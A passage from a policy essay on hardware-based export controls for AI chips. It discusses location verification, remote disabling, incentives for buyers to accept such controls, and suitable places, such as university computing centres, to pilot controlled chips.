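An exporter in that position may decide it does not need the importer's trust. *International Security Applications* acknowledges that a country can enforce its own export controls with a device that nobody else trusts, although openness would help trade. Foreign neoclouds' acceptance of Nvidia's tracking software suggests that buyers with few alternatives will tolerate a lot. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could require new AI chips to prove their location in order to function. Whoever ran the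 servers that confirmed a chip's location could then disable the chip by not responding. Petrie and colleagues would reduce this danger by letting chips use several countries' servers and by hiding each chip's identity from the servers, though an operator could set its server to reject anonymous requests.

The exporter can also persuade buyers to accept a control by making the purchase more attractive. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that reliable checks could allow the United States to export chips more widely without intrusive surveillance. If a promise of faster licences and larger shipments were worth another $200 million to the invented company, its limit would rise from 15 to 25 per cent without any change to the chip. The promise would have to be binding, because a government that might misuse an off-switch might also break its word on supply.

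*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes adoption as a bigger obstacle than engineering and suggests subsidising the first controlled chips for public services, including national health systems. A subsidy would give buyers more reason to adopt the chips, but a health service would be a poor place to test an off-switch, because a shutdown could harm patients. A university computing centre would be safer, because its researchers could wait or rent other machines if the chips stopped. They could also look for flaws in the control.
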